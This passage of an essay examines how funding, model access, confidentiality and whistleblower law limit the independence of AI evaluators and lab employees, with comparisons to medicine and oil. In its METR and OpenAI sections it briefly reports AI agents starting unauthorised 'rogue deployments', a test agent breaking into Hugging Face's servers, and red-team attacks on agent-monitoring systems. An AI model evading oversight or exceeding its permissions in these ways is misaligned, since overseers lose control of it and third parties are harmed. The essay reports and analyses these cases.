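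A firewall also covers only the money that passes through it. Volkswagen, Daimler and BMW have contributed to HEI, but they also funded a separate research group in Germany. In 2014 that group commissioned a test in which ten monkeys breathed diesel exhaust. Some of the exhaust came from a Volkswagen with software that lowered its emissions during tests.

### The alcohol trial that officials offered to the industry

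In the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial (MACH), the US National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), planned to randomly assign about 7,800 people aged 50 or over to one drink a day or none, and to follow them for about six years. Five drinks companies pledged $67.7 million of the roughly $100 million cost. They were to pay through a charity, the Foundation for the NIH, which was supposed to keep donors away from the science.

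In March 2018, *The New York Times* reported that officials and scientists had courted the companies in 2013 and 2014, well before the trial began. The scientist who later led the trial took part, and their presentations suggested that a trial could show moderate drinking to be safe and good for health. An NIH review found that staff had hidden these contacts from colleagues and steered the grant towards a favoured team. The contacts also appeared to be an attempt to frame the trial to find a benefit. The NIH ended the trial in June 2018, after 105 people had enrolled.

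Raising the money was not kept separate from choosing the question. People who wanted the companies' money had offered them a trial they would like, so the companies did not need to interfere later.

That mattered because MACH was designed to measure heart disease and diabetes, and was too small and too short to detect most effects on cancer. Suppose half the participants were women, about 1,950 in each group, and 3.5 in every 1,000 developed breast cancer each year. After six years, about 41 of the women who abstained would have developed it. If a daily drink raised the risk by 10%, about 45 of the drinkers would have. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of four cases, so the trial could have reported a benefit for the heart and missed the extra cancers without anyone falsifying data.

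### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, released FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days, and the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support.

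In January 2025, a post on LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for Epoch had not known about OpenAI's funding. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the group's contract had stopped it from revealing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, apart from a set of 50 that Epoch was arranging to hold back. OpenAI had promised not to train models on the problems, but only verbally.

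OpenAI therefore held most of the powers in the table. It paid, saw the data, and controlled when Epoch could disclose the relationship. Even a company that keeps a promise not to train on the answers can use such access to its advantage, for example by running the test repeatedly and announcing the best version's score.

The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had probably used more computing power in its own test, the released model was a different version, and the set of problems had changed, so the result isn't evidence of cheating. But outsiders could not rule out the less innocent explanations, and an independent benchmark is supposed to let them do that. Models much stronger than o3 now exist, but a similar contract would cast the same doubt on their scores.

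### What METR accepts from the labs

METR, which has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, relies mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It does accept "significant free tokens" from them, which means free use of their models. METR uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Without them, it would have to raise money to cover that use.

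METR's rules on individual donors have become stricter. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, described an earlier policy of accepting gifts from lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made or directed by a frontier lab employee.

METR keeps labs' information confidential in return for access. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. When a lab shares an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename, and only the researchers evaluating the model can see its outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. They also learn to avoid less obvious leaks, such as betting on inside information in public forecasting markets.

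Staff may not use non-public information to comment on a lab, except in official publications. For example, they may point out that a lab's safety policy lacks a component, but should not say that no lab has anything close to some capability. This rule is necessary because no lab would share its models with a group that gossiped about them. But it prevents some of the best-informed people outside the labs from casually correcting claims they know are wrong.

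METR has gained more control over publication. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that METR's early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude was done under non-disclosure agreements and should not be called an audit. Some later arrangements required METR to submit its reports to companies for approval.

METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored those models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft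 a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response.

The companies still had other ways to protect themselves. Each could remove or anonymise its non-public information, and METR flagged a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. Each could also leave silently at any point before approving the use of its information. Readers therefore know which four companies finished but can't tell whether a fifth started and left, a problem medicine also has with unpublished trials.

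### Why access is a form of dependence

METR wrote with unusual frankness that its need for good working relationships with the labs influenced the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and made METR slower to challenge redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. This kind of influence is hard to detect from outside because an editor might have made many of the same cuts for ordinary reasons.

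A lab can withdraw access just as a donor can withdraw a grant, but access is harder to replace. If one foundation stops funding METR, another can replace the money, but only Anthropic can share its unreleased models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

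A lab can hinder evaluators without cutting them off completely. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists smaller obstacles, such as very low limits on how many questions an evaluator can send, or changes to a model halfway through a test. Evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks, and sometimes get only days. Most of these problems may be accidental, but an evaluator needs someone at the company to take an interest in fixing them. Access also depends on employees' willingness to talk. OpenAI dismissed three researchers, one of whom blamed his dealings with METR, and this could make employees less willing to talk even if no contract changes.

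There is some evidence that criticism does not automatically end access. METR's *Updates* lists an exercise, published in March 2026, in which a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR has since tested a new Claude model before release and reviewed parts of two of Anthropic's risk reports. In October it published a similar exercise at OpenAI, with similar results. But the companies had invited METR to find these weaknesses and could fix them. A finding that a company should not release its main product would be a harder test of whether access survives criticism.

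*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators and labs agree on access to systems, information and staff before a review begins. This would make it harder for the lab to restrict access when evaluators want to follow up on something worrying. The paper also warns that a review loses credibility if the company controls the evaluators' notes and records. Such an agreement protects the current review, but it can't require the company to invite the same evaluators back.

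### Standards for evaluators and the auditors due in December 2026

Evaluators have begun to write shared standards for their work. Eight organisations, including METR, RAND and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. The forum has published its first standard, AEF-1. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the standard forbids payment that depends on results, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a client, and protects their freedom to choose their methods.

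An auditor paid a fixed fee may still hope to be hired again. Auditors in other industries often face a cap on how much of their income can come from one client, typically 10% or 15%. Such a cap would be hard to apply here because there are so few frontier labs. An audit firm that charged six labs equal fees and had no other work would get 16.7% of its income from each, which exceeds both limits.

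The best evidence on changing who pays auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many readings came out just below the legal limit. In an experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some of them, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and checked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment rule.

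Similar proposals exist for AI. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that regulators make companies pay for evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a common fund that the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, would help start. This fund would weaken the tie between any one lab and its assessor. But if the industry body also chose the assessors, the fund would resemble HEI without the EPA, since all the sponsors would share an interest in light regulation.

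The US government has so far taken a weaker approach. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would each "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" and form internal safety teams by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies' minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

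The deadlines are in an awkward order, because the companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards that an auditor would presumably check. They will also hire the auditors themselves, although *Frontier AI Auditing* called for progress away from direct payment by the end of 2026. The commitments could still be valuable, because they would bring outside checks to companies that have had few. Their value will depend on the contracts, and each company could help readers judge by publishing the terms on access, publication and dismissal when it names its auditor.

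### Donations from people who own lab shares

A group can refuse a lab's money and still depend on the lab's success if its donors hold the lab's shares. In January 2026, Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Investors valued the company at $380 billion the following month. At that price, the pledge covered about $3 billion for every 1% of the company the founders owned. Employees have pledged shares too, and Anthropic has matched some of these gifts. A $6 billion share sale and plans for a stock market listing were turning this paper wealth into cash they could donate.

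The founders did not name recipients. Donors close to Anthropic already support AI safety research, global health and animal welfare, and many use advisers and funds from the effective altruism movement. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, traces several of these ties. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The article found no evidence that he had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants since joining the company.

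Money from early investors in AI labs is already widespread in AI safety work. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, who provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, also invested in that round. Tallinn backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations METR lists among its sources of support. METR's ban on gifts from lab employees therefore does not exclude money from a lab's investors.

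*Who Funds the Watchdogs* also reports that Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates the labs' safety practices, and that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first, but it has also lowered the company's score. The ranking could be due to bias or to Anthropic having better practices than its rivals. SaferAI could test for bias by asking people without such ties to score the same documents with the company names removed, though some companies would be easy to recognise.

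Critics of these donations argue that they make a group less able to criticise even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose a policy group gets half its income from Anthropic shareholders and is deciding whether to recommend a law that would halve the company's value. Its researchers may be honest, but they know that the law could lead to their colleagues being laid off. Donors also give to work they believe in, and someone who chose to help build frontier models is more likely to support better testing than a campaign to stop building them. Over time, the groups that want testing would grow faster than the groups that want a halt, much as drug companies' grants multiplied the work of scientists who already used methods that suited the companies.

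This argument assumes that lab employees donate in broadly similar ways. They may not, since hundreds of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* and some may want tighter limits than their employers do. Researchers could check by recording which groups have recommended binding limits on the labs, then comparing their income over the next five years with that of similar groups that have not. They would need to control for differences in size and quality.

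The main reply is that refusing the money would leave independent work underfunded. The field has few large donors, and losing one can be serious. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood Research's income almost disappeared between 2023 and 2024, although accounts can exaggerate such a fall if a group records a multi-year grant in a single year. Independent groups also compete with the labs for staff. Barnes wrote that METR needed people who could otherwise work at a lab, and that fundraising limited its hiring because the companies' pay was rising rapidly.

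METR's experience weakens this reply, at least for well-known evaluators. METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and its current rules bar donations from lab employees. A small campaign group or new research organisation probably couldn't replace those donations as easily.

The risk also depends on what the recipient does. A fellowship that trains researchers can accept a gift from an Anthropic employee with less risk than an organisation that decides whether Anthropic's models are safe. A group that accepts such money can reduce its dependence by selling donated shares immediately, asking for several years' funding in advance, and capping the share of its budget that comes from people with a stake in any one lab. Selling the shares protects only the gift already made, because the donor's next gift will still depend on the company's share price.

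## What lab employees may say and how their knowledge gets out

Outside evaluators see what a lab has agreed to show them, and even METR's improved terms let a company remove private details or withdraw without announcing it. Outsiders hear about ignored warnings, unreported accidents and managers' private opinions only if an employee talks.

### What ExxonMobil's scientists knew

The oil industry has the best-measured gap between what a company's experts knew and what its executives told the public. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes collected all known projections of global warming that scientists at Exxon, and later ExxonMobil, made or reported between 1977 and 2003, and compared them with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the test. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming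 per decade, about the same as in academic and government models.

The company's scientists also rejected the idea of a coming ice age and correctly estimated when human-caused warming would become detectable. Yet in 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed climate projections as based on unproven models or speculation.

ExxonMobil's scientists knew no more about the climate than academics did, and they published some of their projections in journals. The public lacked evidence that the company's own experts agreed with outside experts. Journalists uncovered many of the internal documents in 2015, more than 30 years after Exxon's scientists wrote the earliest of them. ExxonMobil denies that the documents show it misled anyone.

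AI critics need specific facts from insiders, such as test results and how managers responded to them, because university researchers can't study an unreleased model the way climate scientists could study the atmosphere. Several lab leaders already admit in public that their technology could be catastrophic, so a leaked memo with the same admission would add little.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, describes a letter dated 29 October in which 20 House Democrats told OpenAI that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach. The employees thought OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time, according to the letter, which cited *The New York Times*. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings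 in its August reply to an earlier letter from Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who led the group.

### Drug researchers whose sponsors tried to silence them

In the late 1980s Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed to compare Synthroid, the leading thyroid drug, with three cheaper versions. Synthroid's manufacturer paid for the study, and the contract barred her from publishing without its written consent. She found that the four drugs were equivalent. The company, by then owned by Boots, attacked her methods and threatened to sue. The university's lawyers told her they would not defend her, and in January 1995 she withdrew the paper shortly before *JAMA* was due to print it. A company employee then published his own analysis of her data and concluded the opposite.

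*JAMA* published Dong's paper in April 1997, after a newspaper exposed the dispute. She and her co-authors estimated that switching to the cheaper versions could save Americans $356 million a year. At that rate, the 27-month delay cost patients and insurers up to $800 million, though many patients would have stayed with Synthroid whatever the paper showed.

Nancy Olivieri's dispute with the drug company Apotex was about patient safety. Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, was testing deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from the body. In 1996 she concluded that it was failing in some patients, and the hospital's ethics board told her to inform them. Apotex disagreed with her reading of the data, ended the trials and warned of legal action if she broke her confidentiality agreement. She told the patients anyway. She later identified a possible risk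 to the liver and published her findings in 1998.

The University of Toronto was negotiating a large donation from Apotex at the time. The hospital removed Olivieri as head of a research programme in January 1999, but after an outcry it restored much of her authority within weeks. In 2001, an inquiry commissioned by the Canadian Association of University Teachers found that she had been right to warn patients and that the university and hospital should have supported her more effectively.

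Other specialists still disagreed with Olivieri about the drug. European regulators approved deferiprone in 1999, and the FDA approved it in 2011 for patients whose existing treatment was not working well enough. But patients in a trial need to hear about a possible danger before experts have settled how serious it is, so her duty to warn them did not depend on her being right. A lab employee who warns about a model will often be in the same position.

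These cases helped change the rules. In 2001 the University of Toronto and its teaching hospitals barred contracts that stopped researchers from telling participants about risks. That September, the editors in the ICMJE announced that their journals would not publish studies whose sponsors had sole control of the data or could block publication.

Universities largely protected researchers' right to publish, but many allowed sponsors other kinds of control. Michelle Mello and colleagues surveyed administrators at 107 American medical schools for a 2005 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. More than 85% said they would reject a contract that let the sponsor decide whether to publish. Half would let the sponsor draft the paper, and 41% would let it forbid researchers from sharing the data after the trial.

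An academic who tests a lab's model under contract could use the same protections, but they do little for the lab's own staff. Dong and Olivieri worked for institutions that were supposed to defend their right to publish, whereas a lab employee works for the company that wants to keep the result private.

### Confidentiality duties, exit agreements and equity

Labs have good reasons to keep some things secret. A competitor could copy a training method, and a hacker could use a description of a weakness in a monitoring system. Most employees therefore sign a confidentiality agreement that still applies after they leave.

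A non-disparagement clause goes further because it bans even criticism that contains no secrets. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

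Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and it released them from the non-disparagement clause unless the clause also bound the company. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision allowing it to.

Anthropic had used such clauses more narrowly. In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that some former Anthropic employees had signed non-disparagement agreements that they could not disclose. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that the company had included such terms in its standard severance agreements and some foreign employment contracts, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic was removing them because they conflicted with its mission. He added that former staff were free to reveal that they had signed, and that Anthropic would not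 enforce the clause against anyone raising safety concerns. That promise covers the most important subject, but a former employee hoping to criticise the company's lobbying, for example, might still have wanted legal advice.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing concerns, and that they were among the few people who could hold the companies "accountable to the public", as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, but asked for anonymous ways to report risks and a promise not to retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed.

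Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected to the letter because safety teams need their colleagues' trust. He called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation", TIME reported. Engineers who expect safety staff to repeat what they hear will stop telling them about problems. Achiam's concern is reasonable, but the letter asked companies to set up internal channels first. And trust protects the public only if managers act on what the safety team tells them.

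Removing a clause does not remove the other pressures. Shares in a private company are hard to sell without its cooperation, so a former employee may stay quiet to remain on good terms. An employee who loses the job also loses any unvested shares. An employer rarely has to admit why it fired someone. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation, and that the remaining staff know this.

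### What whistleblower law protects

The United States has no general federal law protecting private-sector whistleblowers. Separate statutes cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, but most warnings about AI fall outside them. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous may be unable to name any law the company has broken.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main exception. The EU instead relies on its general whistleblower directive, which has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

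| | Who is protected | What they must reasonably believe | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | The company has broken the act, or its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to investigate |
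| Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI company employees | The company has broken the law, or there is a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Government bodies and people inside the company |
| EU directive | Employees, contractors and former staff, among others | The company has breached EU law or is very likely to | The employer or the authorities, and the public under certain conditions |

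SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer who expected a test agent to break into another company's servers, as happened to Hugging Face, might struggle to show that she feared harm on that scale.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An employee who reports that the company is ignoring its framework is therefore reporting a violation of the law, even if the immediate danger is small. This makes precise frameworks valuable to employees, because a vague one is hard to violate. Those developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on any investigation.

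The act leaves out many people, probably including a product manager who sees a test report by chance. It also doesn't protect people for talking to journalists, critics or outside evaluators. California's older labour law covers all employees, but generally only when they report a suspected violation of law.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues favour the bill because an employee would not have to identify a broken law or predict a catastrophe to be protected. Federal employees have been protected under a similar standard for decades. The bill would also stop companies from using arbitration clauses to keep retaliation disputes out of court. In August 2026, these protections were still proposals.

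The EU directive covers only reports of a breach of law, but the AI Act makes a breach easier to find. It requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models, so failing to do this is a breach. The directive can also protect someone who goes public after the authorities fail to act, or because they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. It's uncertain how much this helps an engineer in San Francisco whose contract is under Californian law.

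### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, on which Balesni also worked. Wang was a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures.

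Each of the three said they were given a different reason. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email.

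They gave a fuller account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* says that Korbak had tried to follow policies the company was still developing during the investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He had kept his managers informed, coordinated with board members and executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

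The three also denied leaking information to the news site The Information, which had reported that a new OpenAI model might be harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their work on limiting such designs.

OpenAI denies punishing them for raising concerns. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said each had violated policy more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which a research leader agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

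Later reports gave a possible reason for the company's suspicion. As Constantin describes, OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. OpenAI suspected that someone had passed model designs to an outside expert, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The dismissals came after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, which may have made managers unusually worried about leaks.

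Using disappearing messages is consistent with leaking secrets, but also with ordinary caution, since they limit what a stolen phone reveals. OpenAI had also invited Redwood and one other organisation to examine its records, so some contact with Greenblatt may have been part of the job.

The public can't yet tell who is right, but some of the missing evidence should still exist. OpenAI could check Wang's requests to the IT department and Balesni's messages to his managers. It could also publish the information policy that applied in the summer of 2026 and state whether it had dismissed anyone before for the same conduct. The researchers have an interest in presenting their conduct favourably, and OpenAI may have evidence it can't release for legal reasons. But OpenAI made the accusation and holds most of the records.

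OpenAI had an earlier dispute of this kind in 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, for allegedly leaking information. By his account, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* discusses, he had shared a document on safety planning with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything he considered sensitive. In both disputes, staff said they had followed the company's normal practice for consulting outsiders.

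SB 53 probably wouldn't protect conversations with METR, even though OpenAI brought METR in, because an evaluator is neither a government authority nor a manager. The contract between a lab and an evaluator could protect these conversations instead. It should name the employees who may speak to the evaluator, list what they may share, specify an approved messaging system that keeps records, and forbid the lab from punishing anyone for staying within those terms. Both sides would then have evidence if a dispute arose. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules of this kind, so that no employee has to guess what is allowed.

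### Five ways for employees to speak

Employees can reach outsiders through channels that differ in how much they reveal and how much they cost.

| Channel | What outsiders can learn | Main risk to the employee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned briefing | Test results, logs, internal practices | Breaking unclear rules on what to share | The company sets the scope |
| Joint statement | Opinions that many employees share | Small if senior staff sign too | The wording has to suit everyone |
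| Public dissent while employed | One person's opinion, in their own words | Losing colleagues' trust or permission to give interviews | Little confidential evidence |
| Resignation letter | Why someone left | Losing salary and unvested shares | The confidentiality duty continues, and the person no longer has access |
| Protected report | Often nothing, though a regulator may get strong evidence | Retaliation, which may be hard to prove | Narrow legal coverage |

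An authorized briefing can reveal the most. METR and Redwood used OpenAI's records to show how large the Hugging Face attack was and how badly the agents had behaved. The investigators called their work brief. In a letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had provided data for only a limited period and whether it had refused any of the investigators' requests. The letter's footnotes cite posts on X by Korbak and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, so public comments by people who worked on an investigation can help lawmakers ask better questions.

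*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement with 1,171 signatories, was much safer for employees to sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. OpenAI published a supportive response, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Achiam, who had objected to the Right to Warn letter two years earlier, also signed.

The request had to be modest to attract broad support. Signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, although NPR described the statement as a call for a slowdown. Some signatories went further in personal comments on *Pacing the Frontier*. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it. But the site carries only 76 personal comments,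 so at least 93% of signatories added nothing to the common text. A critic can cite the statement as evidence that many lab employees want the option of slowing down, but not as evidence that 1,171 of them want a pause.

Employees can say more when they speak for themselves. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that it could happen within a few years. Interviews are more restricted than posts, because a communications department may want to approve and edit them. An employee who embarrasses the company might keep the job but be refused permission for another interview. Some critics argue that a researcher who accepts such limits helps the company look safer than the researcher believes it is. Whether that is true depends on what the researcher leaves out. Declining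 to discuss policy is ordinary professional caution, but an optimistic talk about safety research can mislead if the speaker privately thinks the whole project should stop.

Hubinger and Marks were responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months. On 8 September he announced that he was leaving the AI industry. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that he gave up his equity and wrote that AI's own developers sincerely thought it could wipe out humanity before 2030. Coxon also accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly.

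Dozens of members of Congress responded to Coxon's letter with calls for action, even though he revealed no secret technology and lab leaders had given similar warnings for years. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from lab staff and included politicians who rarely discussed AI. Coxon's sacrifice made his sincerity hard to doubt, and current employees confirmed within days that he had described their beliefs accurately. The Hugging Face breach had also made the subject urgent, so his letter might have attracted less attention a year earlier.

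The attention did not quickly lead to legislation. Republican leaders in the House gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent, and members had only four more days in session before the November elections. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that extreme predictions usually undermine a speaker's credibility. Coxon had also been at the company for only four months, which is a short time to learn how a company makes decisions. He was well placed to report what his colleagues believed, but a longer-serving employee would have known more about how managers responded to those beliefs.

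A safety team can also lose influence when its members protest publicly. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a recurring pattern at technology companies, in which executives lose interest in a safety team, some members speak out, and the company dissolves the team and declares its work everyone's responsibility. The protest may not cause the closure, since the team has usually lost support by then, but an employee whose team still has influence has more to lose by speaking out.

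A protected report suits someone with specific evidence, such as a log that contradicts what the company told a regulator. The authorities can demand further records, which no journalist can do. But the public may never learn that the report exists. From 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised annual summaries of reports. These may be the first official indication of whether lab employees use this channel.

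### What critics owe their sources

Employees bear most of the risk when they talk to critics. A critic who learns a secret from a friend at a lab gets a better argument, but the friend could lose their job, unvested shares and, for some foreign staff, the right to stay in the country. The friend may also have no legal protection, because a private critic is not an authority under SB 53. Critics therefore should not casually press for secrets. Asking "Is your new model better at hacking?" at a party puts a friend in a difficult position, because even a refusal to answer can reveal something. A critic can instead ask which public claims are misleading, or which published results deserve more attention.

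If a critic needs confidential information, they should ask openly, explain how they intend to use it and give the employee time to get legal advice. Taking the evidence to a regulator first may protect the employee better, and is worth the delay unless the danger is immediate.

Protecting a source takes more than leaving out a name. Suppose 40 people at a lab know that a safety test failed. If a critic publicly attributes the result to "a researcher on the evaluation team", the number of suspects might fall to eight. If colleagues know that the critic lives with one of the eight, the company will question that person first, even if someone else was the source. In a field this small, the critic should publish only the details needed to support the claim and should ask the source which facts could identify them.

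The OpenAI dismissals complicate the usual advice on secure communication. Disappearing messages protect the content of a conversation, but a company may treat them as a sign of guilt, and they destroy evidence that could clear the employee. Employees whose jobs include talking to outsiders are probably safer using an approved channel that keeps records. An employee who intends to report wrongdoing should consult a lawyer before contacting a critic, and should avoid using company devices.

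A critic also shouldn't treat silence as agreement. On the day *Pacing the Frontier* came out, about 90% of Anthropic's staff had not signed it. Some presumably disagreed with it, but others may have been on holiday, disliked the wording or avoided all petitions.

Silence is even less informative when a contract requires it. Suppose 40% of the people leaving a lab have serious safety concerns, and half of those would speak publicly if free to. Then 25% of the leavers who stay silent would have concerns, so silence would be mildly reassuring. If a non-disparagement clause cuts the share who speak from 50% to 5%, about 39% of the silent leavers have concerns, and outsiders learn almost nothing from their silence. OpenAI's former agreements were especially misleading because employees could not disclose that they had signed them, so outsiders did not know to discount the silence.

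The same caution applies to critics who assume that quiet employees agree with them. A critic who wants to know what lab staff think could ask for an anonymous survey by an independent organisation, with results broken down by job type only where groups are large enough to hide individuals.

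## How critics and lab employees argue in forums, meetings and protests

Contracts are only one reason lab employees keep quiet in public. An Anthropic employee, speaking personally in a LessWrong comment, listed several others. The most important was lack of time. Posting in public made this problem worse because colleagues waiting for an answer could see the employee arguing with strangers instead.

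The other reasons made each exchange harder. Technical threads turned into campaigns against Anthropic. Readers assumed that the employee shared the company's "house belief", some were rude, and some might quote the employee with hostile intent. The employee especially feared that readers would take a statement about what Anthropic should do as a promise and then feel deceived. Confidentiality made any question about the company's plans awkward.

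The employee proposed remedies that would take little effort. Critics could discuss the technical question for longer before turning to what the company should do, and say when they were changing the subject. They could write "many Anthropic staff seem to believe this" instead of attributing the belief to the person they were talking to. The employee accepted that critics might reasonably try to shame AI developers, but thought X was a better place for it than a research discussion.

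The employee also endorsed Ryan Greenblatt's view that criticism of the labs should be less rude but not necessarily less hostile. "Your test can't detect the failure you say you have ruled out, so you should withdraw the model" is hostile but polite. "Only a liar would publish this test" is rude and gives the company nothing to answer.

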